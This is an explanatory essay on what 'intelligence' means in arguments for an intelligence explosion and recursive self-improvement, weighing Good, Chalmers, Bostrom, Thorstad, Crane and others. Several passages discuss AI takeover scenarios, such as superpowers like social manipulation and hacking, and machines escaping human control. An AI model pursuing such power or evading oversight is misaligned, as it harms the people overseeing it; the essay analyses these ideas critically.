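# What "intelligence" should mean when assessing AI capability and recursive self-improvement

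## Good's argument and the work the word "intelligence" does in it

An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI ability that occurs because each system helps build a more able successor. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. For decades, people discussed it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and among a small group of philosophers. It now bears on ordinary engineering, because AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. This feedback process, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

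Whether recursive self-improvement could outpace the people overseeing it depends on chips, electricity, how quickly good research ideas run out, and what exactly would be growing. The usual answer to the last question is "intelligence", a word with no agreed meaning and no unit. An argument can still be sound when its terms are loose. People reasoned well enough about heat before anyone had a thermometer, but they could not get far with claims about how fast something was heating up. The explosion argument is a similar claim about how fast intelligence would grow.

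### The argument step by step

*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) states the idea without the word "intelligence". It imagines a machine "good enough" to work on designing an even better machine, after which there would be an "explosion" and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) does use the word, placing a small lizard, a human baby and the baby Newton on a single scale of "latent intelligence". Good roughly estimated that a machine at the baby's level would require many times the expense of one at the lizard's, and that reaching Newton's level would add only a small percentage more. One would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".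 He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

The famous version is a single paragraph of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It comes apart into five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
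3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would end up far behind.

Good did not state step 4. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) describes it as one system creating a second, which creates a third, with each better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Many quotations of Good omit the end of his paragraph, where he says the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes this condition and adds that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

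The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities, so it must design machines better than anyone. But this definition is very demanding. A machine that was brilliant at designing AI and terrible at writing poetry could start the same loop of machines designing better machines, yet it would not count as ultraintelligent.

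Step 3 is less secure. A machine that outdoes human designers can make something better than humans can make, but an explosion requires it to make something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap by pointing out that humans made the first such machine, so anything better than humans can make is also better than that machine. He then repeats the reasoning for each later machine, which is more intelligent than its maker, therefore a better designer, and therefore able to build something its maker could not. Good's definition guarantees that the more intelligent machine is a better designer in the first round, but this is an assumption in every later round.

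Good starts with "activities", in the plural, but by step 5 he treats intelligence as a single quantity that can explode and that humans have less of than machines do.

### Rank, amount and design skill

According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history. Chalmers's version relies heavily on its chosen quantity, intelligence. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. If each system can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeds its maker, enough generations will lead to AI++.

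Good's argument assumes that we can rank systems by intelligence, that we can meaningfully say how much more intelligent one system is than another, and that more intelligent systems are better at designing AI.

Chalmers concedes that without a ranking of systems by intelligence, the notion of an AI+ "does not even make sense". There is some evidence for such a ranking among humans, since scores on different mental tests correlate and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for much of the correlation. But some researchers regard *g* as a statistical artifact, and correlations that hold among people need not hold among machines. If one system is better at proofs and another at planning, it is unclear which is more intelligent. Good avoids this problem for his first machine, which surpasses every human at every intellectual activity and so ranks above them however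 the activities are weighted. Its descendants may be harder to rank against one another.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came second but not whether they were a second or an hour behind. A cardinal scale, such as the runners' times, also gives meaning to the size of the differences or ratios. The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is about the size of the gains. Suppose each generation of AI scores twice as high as the one before on some test, and two other testers rescale the same results.

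| Generation | Original score | Logarithm of the score (base 2) | 1 minus 1/score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

All three columns rank the systems identically, but one shows runaway growth, one steady growth and one a plateau. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposes admitting only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This does little to solve the problem, because those intuitions come from comparing people and animals and fail above the human level, where the argument relies on them.

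Better scales exist for narrow skills. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of chess. In theory, a given gap in Elo rating corresponds to the same chance of winning whether the players are beginners or masters. A chess program's Elo rating rises roughly linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, so the same program's growth can look linear or exponential depending on whether we measure playing strength or computing power.

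Chalmers considers the assumption about design skill the most crucial. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then level off about 21% above their starting point. Yudkowsky compares the issue to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each neutron leads on average to more than one further neutron. Nick Bostrom's growth equation sets the effort put into improving a system against the system's resistance to improvement. Chalmers finds some plausibility in proportionality. He writes that relatively small differences in design capacity seem to separate Turing from an average person, and that they made the difference between a computer and nothing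 of importance. But "relatively small" is itself a judgment about amounts, so the example depends on the assumption about scale.

Chalmers tries to avoid the word "intelligence" altogether. He replaces it with two capacities: G, which is self-amplifying, and H, which people care about and which rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. This removes the need for a single ranking of minds and makes the link between design skill and other abilities an open question rather than a matter of definition. But the argument still depends on amounts of G. In his formal version, a system with twice as much G as another must be able to build a system with at least twice as much G as the other can build, and "twice as much" is meaningless on a scale that only ranks systems.

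Yudkowsky is more relaxed about definitions. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit narrow targets in many fields without wasting computation, but he warns that this definition may not suit the debate. Someone who asks why fire is hot can point at a fire and learn from the answer what fire is. Likewise, intelligence can be the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that plays chess and invents guns, and if a machine can build a structure around a star, it hardly matters what anyone calls it. That is a fair reply to people who hope to dismiss the danger by disputing the definition. It helps less with forecasting, for which Yudkowsky himself suggests reasoning about growth in quantities closer to what people can observe.

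### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Writers also differ about the feedback process. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit Yudkowsky's earlier work with strictly defining it as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. They also describe a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which runs from programs that alter their own code to no benefit, through systems that get better within a fixed method, to systems that improve their own ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

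Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* sets a different threshold for recursive self-improvement, requiring an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic writes that "We are not there yet", although by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", counting cases where humans still do almost all of the work, where an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and where the gains quickly taper off.

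In late 2026, recursive self-improvement is well under way in Ord's sense but has not begun in Anthropic's. A process could also meet Anthropic's definition but not the strict one, as when an AI builds its successors without any human help but uses the same method every time. The reverse would be true of a laboratory full of people who got steadily better at improving AI because each model made them better researchers.

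A survey of the field from November 2026 offers a way to keep these things separate. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the name Improver to whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. In simplified notation, their account of one round of improvement is

X(next) = Improver(X, feedback)

where X is the thing undergoing change: an answer, the AI model, the tools and memory around it, or its training environment. An agent might revise its tools and memory a hundred times and fix more software bugs after each revision, while the routine that proposes and tests the revisions stays exactly as a programmer wrote it. Its task performance would climb and its ability to improve would stand still. For Liu and colleagues the process becomes recursive when the Improver is itself among the things that improve. Programming is the awkward case,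 since the same skill can raise a benchmark score and help to build the next model. Whether it does both is something to measure. Good never faced the question, because his machine excelled at everything by definition.

Even a better Improver would not guarantee acceleration, since the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than the Improver's ability to find them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that there is no common measure of the automation of AI research. It distinguishes gains in capability, which let AI do more kinds of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which supply more AI labor from the same chips. Ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability might speed up a laboratory considerably without any of them being more intelligent.

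### How AI researchers divided

These ambiguities recur when researchers discuss the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

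In these interviews, an intelligence explosion meant AI developing more advanced AI, which would develop still more advanced AI, faster and better each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities" and eventually needing no human intervention. A variant in the interview script has "explosive growth" instead, which is different because exponential growth can be slow. Both versions define the term by how fast capabilities grow, without mentioning intelligence or naming a scale for measuring the growth.

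Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion", both of them junior academics. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, so accepting that AI could improve itself, expecting an explosion and worrying about the outcome were three different positions. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental progress, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. To explain the disagreement, people in the laboratories cited their firsthand experience of rapid progress, and skeptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Fifteen participants also distinguished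 having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI, which is a reason to doubt that "design skill" is a single ability.

The 25 participants were not a random sample. Ten came through personal networks and referrals, and the interviews predate every model released in 2026. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the head counts, which can't be generalized to the profession.

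A forecaster said of red lines, the limits that should trigger a response from developers or governments, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. Attempts to define "intelligence" precisely have the same problem. Anyone who proposes a meaning for the word, or a substitute for it, has to say what the proposal measures and whether the result is a ranking or an amount.

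Good thought the intelligence explosion could happen even if the machines had no minds. He answered the objection that machines lack motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. Chalmers stipulates that only behavior matters for this argument, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

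The explosion argument may fail once we choose a specific measure of intelligence. An Elo rating, for example, is precise and doesn't require a program to have a mind, but a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs.

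## The charge that the argument changes its meaning of "intelligence"

An argument is equivocal when it uses one word in two senses but works only if the senses are the same. Critics of the intelligence explosion think its defenders make this mistake with "intelligence". They say the defenders cite cognitive skills, such as writing code, proving theorems and passing examinations, as evidence that machines are gaining intelligence, but then use the word in their predictions to mean the power to reach goals, even against human opposition.

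Brock (2026) makes the charge irritably in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He complains that on the podcasts he monitors, "Better at a task becomes generally smarter", and generally smarter is then taken to mean able to pursue a future of its own choosing. His title refers to a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), who pointed out that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. Brock finds the comparison a vivid picture of helplessness, but he objects that it leaves out which capacities put the gorillas in that position and whether software has them.

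An argument that equivocates is missing a premise, in this case one connecting cognitive skills with power. Its conclusion may still be true, and somebody may be able to supply the premise.

### Three meanings in one book

Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, makes the charge in most detail. He finds Bostrom using "intelligence" in three ways:

- **Human range:** the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
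- **Single quantity:** a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, something like an IQ score.
- **Planning skill:** being good at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

Bostrom reasons that building AI is a cognitive task, so a machine that beats people at cognitive tasks will beat them at building AI. That relies on the human-range meaning. He then describes the growth that would follow with an equation:

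rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's term for how much of that effort each further improvement takes. Once the system does its own design work, more intelligence means more optimization power, which raises intelligence further. But the equation needs a single quantity. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no one variable to put into it. If intelligence is a single quantity, the equation makes sense, but a machine could score very high on IQ tests and be useless at building AI.

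Fodor finds similar switches in meaning elsewhere in Bostrom's book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Fodor argues that only a machine with the full human range of abilities would plausibly have them all. Bostrom also says such a machine could have an absurd final goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. Fodor finds this believable of a machine that is only good at planning, but very hard to believe of one that also excels at moral reflection and at questioning its own aims.

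| Outcome | Human range | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rise far beyond human level | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Bostrom's story needs all four outcomes, and no column makes all four likely. Fodor admits that the individual verdicts are vague and subjective.

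The top left entry, "highly unlikely", seems too strong. A machine that beats people at every cognitive task also beats them at improving each skill, so it can build something better than people can. This reasoning is sound using only the human-range meaning of "intelligence". It doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be, which is a reason to write "unclear" instead.

The mathematics of an explosion also does not require a single variable. Suppose AI design takes two skills, coding and research judgment. In each generation, coding rises by a tenth of the previous system's judgment, and judgment rises by a tenth of the previous system's coding. If both start at 100, both go to 110, then 121, then about 133, growing 10% a generation just as a single quantity would. If judgment is stuck at 100, however, coding rises by only 10 points a generation, to 110, 120 and 130. So an explosion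 can happen with several distinct abilities, provided that the ones AI design depends on raise one another and none of them gets stuck. Many of the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected having ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out, which would correspond to judgment getting stuck.

Bostrom's defenders sometimes answer that critics exaggerate his claims. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing *Superintelligence*, accused him of treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Yudkowsky works, points out that Bostrom never calls intelligence infinite. But Fodor's objection doesn't depend on intelligence being infinite, because a growth equation with a single variable for intelligence treats it as one-dimensional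 whether or not it has a ceiling.

### From skill to power

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding proposes dropping the word "intelligence" and separating cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. He is answering the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. A competent head without arms or legs, he says, could not escape from a lion. People gained their advantage because they had upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain able to acquire culture, and over many generations they built tools that let them avoid going near lions. In his view, the brain is one necessary tool in a large set. He accepts that IQ scores are informative but compares them with a country's GDP, which is also a single informative number produced by countless things, and which nobody expects to explode on reaching a certain level.

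Vinding borrows an example of self-improvement from the software engineer Ramez Naam: Intel designs chips on computers, and its better chips make better computers for designing the next ones. This feedback is real, but Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He therefore treats the possibility of an intelligence explosion as a question about whether the economy can explode. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but doubts that it is about to do so again.

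This makes an explosion harder to achieve partly by definition. If the ability to achieve goals includes factories and power stations, it can't grow much faster than they do, however fast the cognitive part improves. Skill at designing AI could rise enormously inside one company years before the effects were visible in the economy.

Vinding also disagrees with Lukas Gloor, whose published conversation he is answering, about who benefits from a world full of tools. Gloor thinks tools amplify any advantage in intelligence, so a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding replies that everyone else has the tools too, and that a newcomer would have more to master. The answer depends largely on which tools are involved, since software can operate a rented server more easily than a steel mill.

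The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that the effects of AI should be judged by power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that power does not follow from intelligence. People today differ little biologically from people of the distant past, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Knowledge and technology account for most of their greater power.

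A smarter machine therefore need not be more powerful, but it may still gain power, because people give machines power in order to get work out of them. Brock, though impatient with the gorilla argument, also makes this point when he writes that if companies connect software to consequential systems, its failures "need not remain on a screen".

Recursive self-improvement also takes much less power than conquest. A system needs access to code, chips and the results of experiments, and an AI company has good reason to provide them. The distinction between intelligence and power is therefore a strong objection to predictions that machines will take over, but a weaker one to the prediction that they will improve rapidly.

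### Deleting the word

The economist Robin Hanson parodied the explosion argument in 2011 with a "betterness explosion". Someone discovers the beginnings of a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better, including at theories of betterness. After a few rounds, this person can improve everything. Hanson thought that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories are unlikely to add great power.

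The joke's comparison holds if "intelligence" is only a grade that people give to good performance of any kind. Good tea and good cars share no mechanism, so no single improvement would make both better. But the comparison fails if many cognitive skills do share a mechanism.

Hanson's own target was narrower than intelligence in general. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage in which Hanson describes a "local" explosion, where one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and use it to improve very quickly. This scenario requires a single innovation that improves many skills at once, whereas an explosion spread across large companies with enormous budgets could rely on thousands of small innovations.

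*The Futility of Intelligence*, by a blogger writing as XiXiDu, offers a way to test the suspicion that "intelligence" is an empty word. The test is to delete the word from a sentence and see whether the sentence still tells the reader as much. Another version replaces it with "magic". The piece closely imitates an essay in which Yudkowsky attacked "emergence" as a word that people use in place of an explanation.

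One of the examples is the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Without the mention of intelligence, the claim is that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology. The prediction is the same, and the reader knows just as much about how it would come true. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in the original claim doesn't make it less informative either.

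Now suppose the claim were that the AI will invent nanotechnology because it can predict how a molecular machine will behave before anyone builds one, and because laboratories will build whatever it orders. Deleting those reasons would remove any mention of a skill that researchers could test and of a dependence on laboratories that governments could watch.

A reader of the post objected that the test would also condemn good explanations. "The cheetah won because it was fast" is informative because it rules out a head start and lazy competitors. Likewise, saying General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers, technology and luck. Both statements can be informative without describing muscles or neurons.

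A second reader asked how anyone would know that a general was intelligent rather than lucky. Among evenly matched generals, one in sixteen will win four battles in a row by chance. To check, someone would need evidence from outside those battles, such as his results in war games or other generals' opinion of his tactics. Similarly, the cheetah's speed explains its victory because someone could have timed the cheetah on another day.

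This is a fairer test than deletion. "Intelligence" can explain an outcome if researchers can establish it without looking at the outcome. For example, a model's skill at designing training runs, measured in March, might explain why it built a better successor in June. But Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at every intellectual activity, so saying that it designs better machines because it is ultraintelligent only repeats part of the definition.

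### A fuzzy concept, like strength

Defenders of the word "intelligence" don't have to claim that it names a precise quantity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of opinion among AI researchers, with room for positions between the two ends. Realists think of intelligence as one universal capacity that can be measured in any system, while pluralists see many capacities that depend on context and don't reduce to one measure.

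In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. "Strength" is still a useful concept, though it would stop being useful if arm strength did not predict grip strength. Alexander thinks "intelligence" works the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander notes that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate about as closely as grip strength in a person's two hands.

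He also has an answer to Hanson's joke, though he doesn't mention it. Clever attempts to program understanding into AI lose to more computing power and training data, a finding the computer scientist Richard Sutton named "the bitter lesson". OpenAI increased both, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 at a wide range of tasks that nobody had programmed in one by one. So cognitive skills do seem to have some common causes that a developer can increase, while betterness has none.

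Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion is coherent by imagining a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. There is nothing mystical about a certain amount of strength letting a person gain more.

But one box gives only one gain, so a strength explosion needs a series of boxes. Suppose a person has a strength of 100, each box holds a dose that adds 10%, and the first lid takes a strength of exactly 100 to open. If each lid is 20% tighter than the one before, the person reaches 110 and can't open the second box, which takes 120. If each lid is only 5% tighter, the person never has to stop. "Strength" means the same thing in both cases, so clarifying the word can't settle whether the growth continues. That depends on how much strength each dose adds compared with how much tighter each lid gets.

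Alexander's historical examples are also less helpful than they seem. Treating iodine deficiency raised IQ scores, but a population can make that gain only once. Writing let people pass on what they had learned and made them smarter "in a practical sense", as he puts it, perhaps without changing their IQs. Vinding's distinction applies here too, because treating iodine deficiency improved people's brains, whereas writing improved what they could do with the brains they had.

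Fuzziness also makes growth hard to measure. Einstein and a toddler are easy to compare because the gap is huge. But two successive AI models may differ as Tyson and Schwarzenegger do, with the newer one better at coding and worse at writing. With a fuzzy concept, we can still tell that the fiftieth model is far ahead of the first, but we can hardly tell whether the steps in between are getting bigger. Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. He ends by saying that his argument shows an explosion is coherent, and that whether one will happen is a separate question.

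### Chalmers without the word

Chalmers had already tried in 2010 to state the argument without the word "intelligence", using his self-amplifying capacity, G, and the capacity that people care about, H.

The formal version makes "amplifies itself" exact. Write G(x) for the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) for the greatest amount that x could give to a system it builds. G is self-amplifying if people can build something with more G than themselves and if, whenever a later system a has more G than a later system b,

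G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

In words, if one system has a certain percentage more G than another, it can build systems with at least that percentage more G than the other can. Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 1.1. That system has 1.1 times as much G as people do, so it can build one with at least 1.1 times the G of the system people built, or 1.21. The next can have at least 1.331. If every system builds the best successor it can, G passes 100 by the 49th generation.

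The link to H is looser. For any level of H, some level of G must guarantee it. Chalmers points out that G could instead track the ability to build systems that have H. A program that designs excellent chess players doesn't have to play chess well itself, and he suggests that a brilliant designer could create happy systems without being happy itself.

This removes the alleged equivocation, in which "intelligence" meant both a capacity that machines gain and a capacity with dramatic consequences. Chalmers gives the two capacities separate letters and states the connection between them, which he says is not trivial, as a premise that anyone may deny. His list of capacities people care about includes doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy, and he thinks some of these are more likely than others to rise with a self-amplifying capacity. The argument also avoids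 the switch that Fodor objects to, from a broad set of skills to a single quantity, because G can be something as narrow as programming ability.

Chalmers still has to meet the demand for evidence behind the charge. Someone must find a real capacity G, show that it amplifies itself, and show that it raises some capacity H that matters. The point about power also still holds, because a system can have an ability without being in a position to use it. Chalmers accounts for this with "defeaters", his term for circumstances or motives that stop a system from using its abilities. He considers motives the most likely obstacle to an explosion, because people may refuse to build such systems or the systems may not want successors.

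Chalmers's mathematics also has a gap. He writes that if G explodes, H "will explode with it", but his premise about H implies only that H will eventually pass any given level. Suppose H rises by one point each time G is multiplied by ten, which satisfies the premise. If programming ability (G) grows exponentially, at 10% a generation, the ability people care about (H) will keep rising only linearly, by one point roughly every 24 generations.

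### Does the capacity keep growing?

A parody by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences shows how much Good's argument depends on growth. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers, who tells the story in a reply to his critics, thinks the teaching argument probably fails. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would soon hold back further gains. Good's argument has the same form, so if it is better, the reason must be that AI design differs from teaching. In the same reply, Chalmers says that the success of his own case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence.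 He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level. But he disputes that growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad finds an equivocation in the comparison between Turing and an average person that Chalmers offers as evidence for proportionality. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Chalmers could reply that he meant design ability and take that as his G. But then the machines Turing designed would need design ability of their own, and it is not obvious that they had any. Thorstad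 also objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

Thorstad's general case against sustained growth draws on the history of research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The remaining fish are harder for anyone to catch, so AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones. He uses the same history against Bostrom, who assumed that a steady amount of effort had kept AI systems doubling in capacity every eighteen months. If the effort was growing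 steeply, recalcitrance was rising rather than falling.

Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* sets the economic evidence beside a counterargument by the researchers Erdil and Besiroglu, who hold that growth can still reinforce itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Suppose each doubling in capability takes 50% more research effort than the last but also doubles the supply of AI research labor. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each doubling instead takes three times as much effort as the last, progress slows, and the second doubling takes eighteen months.

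The chip figures fall on the accelerating side of that line. An eighteenfold drop in productivity over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling in transistors had also doubled the number of capable chip researchers, progress would have sped up considerably. That didn't happen, because chips couldn't do research. The two sides disagree about whether AI lets chips do research, and the history of a period when people did it can't settle that. Yudkowsky calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

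Another of Thorstad's objections bears more directly on this charge. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar point about more than thirty years of chess programs and asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess.

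Whether growth in performance is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 100 rating points gives a player an expected score of 64%, or odds of nearly two to one. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of performance that does rise exponentially, and there is now at least one. The research organization METR has found exponential growth in the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. But human researchers with growing budgets have mostly produced this trend, so it is weak evidence that AI systems will sustain it by themselves.

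Chalmers relies on a claim that is, in one respect, weaker than the one Thorstad attacks. Thorstad attacks the claim that growth stays exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only until machines are far beyond the human level, which might take a hundred generations, and he allows decades for this. A model published in 1960 projected infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed long before then, but the population still more than doubled. An intelligence explosion could also slow down and still leave machines far more intelligent than people.

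Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not require better minds. He argues that a being that did in one second what hundreds of gifted people on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human, even if the improvement came entirely from speed and numbers. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies fully here. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating electricity all take time, and a larger population of fast AI researchers would still have to wait for them.

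## Tim Crane's objection: machines have no conscious point of view

Unlike Thorstad, Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, does not grant that general intelligence is a meaningful concept. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that today's AI systems have no minds and that talk of superintelligence rests on a mistake about the word "intelligence". His position has seven steps.

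1. A mind needs a single conscious point of view.
2. Hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting a language model at the same moment, and nothing in its design gives it a single point of view.
3. So the model has no mind.
4. To call a thought or an action intelligent is to evaluate it, as people do when they call an action moral or rational. The word does not name a hidden quantity.
5. So there is no general nature of intelligence for researchers to discover and then build into a computer.
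6. So there is no single scale that ranks people, animals and machines by intelligence.
7. So there is no superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes, and no singularity.

Arnold summarized the claims about minds roughly this way, and Crane accepted the summary as clearer than the original. The claims about the word "intelligent" are in Crane's own words.

The list contains two arguments. Only the first, in steps 1 to 3, depends on consciousness. Crane applies the second, in steps 4 to 7, to people as much as to machines. Proving that a chatbot was conscious would therefore not weaken his case against a scale of intelligence, and proving that it wasn't would not rule out a scale on which it ranked above every human.

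Crane could argue that a machine without a mind can't be intelligent, whatever it produces, because he treats intelligence as something we attribute to thinking, and a thing without a mind presumably doesn't think. But Good's machines could still go on designing better machines, even if we didn't call them intelligent.

### One model, many conversations

According to the argument from many users, we would suspect a breakdown if one person wrote everything that a model writes for different users in an hour. Researchers can measure whether a model also contradicts itself when one user rewords a question, but that is a separate matter. Crane takes the model to be the thing that has or lacks a mind, and philosophers have recently disputed this.

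Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, credit Chalmers with the most detailed list of alternatives.

| Candidate | What it is | How it relates to conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An abstract mathematical object, which need not be running anywhere | Takes part in all of them |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | No neat match with any one of them |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | One, unless the provider switches models partway through |
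| Thread | The linked series of runs behind one conversation, whichever models and hardware take part | One |

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a virtual instance to something familiar, the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world run the cart and no single machine contains it, but customers can still rely on finding their items in it.

The difficult case is when a provider switches models during a conversation, for example by sending one message to a standard model and the next to a model built for longer reasoning. If the individual is the virtual instance, the user has talked to two individuals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to identify the individual with the thread. The user then has one partner throughout, but that partner is spread over several machines and models. He describes these partners as "quasi-agents"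 with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

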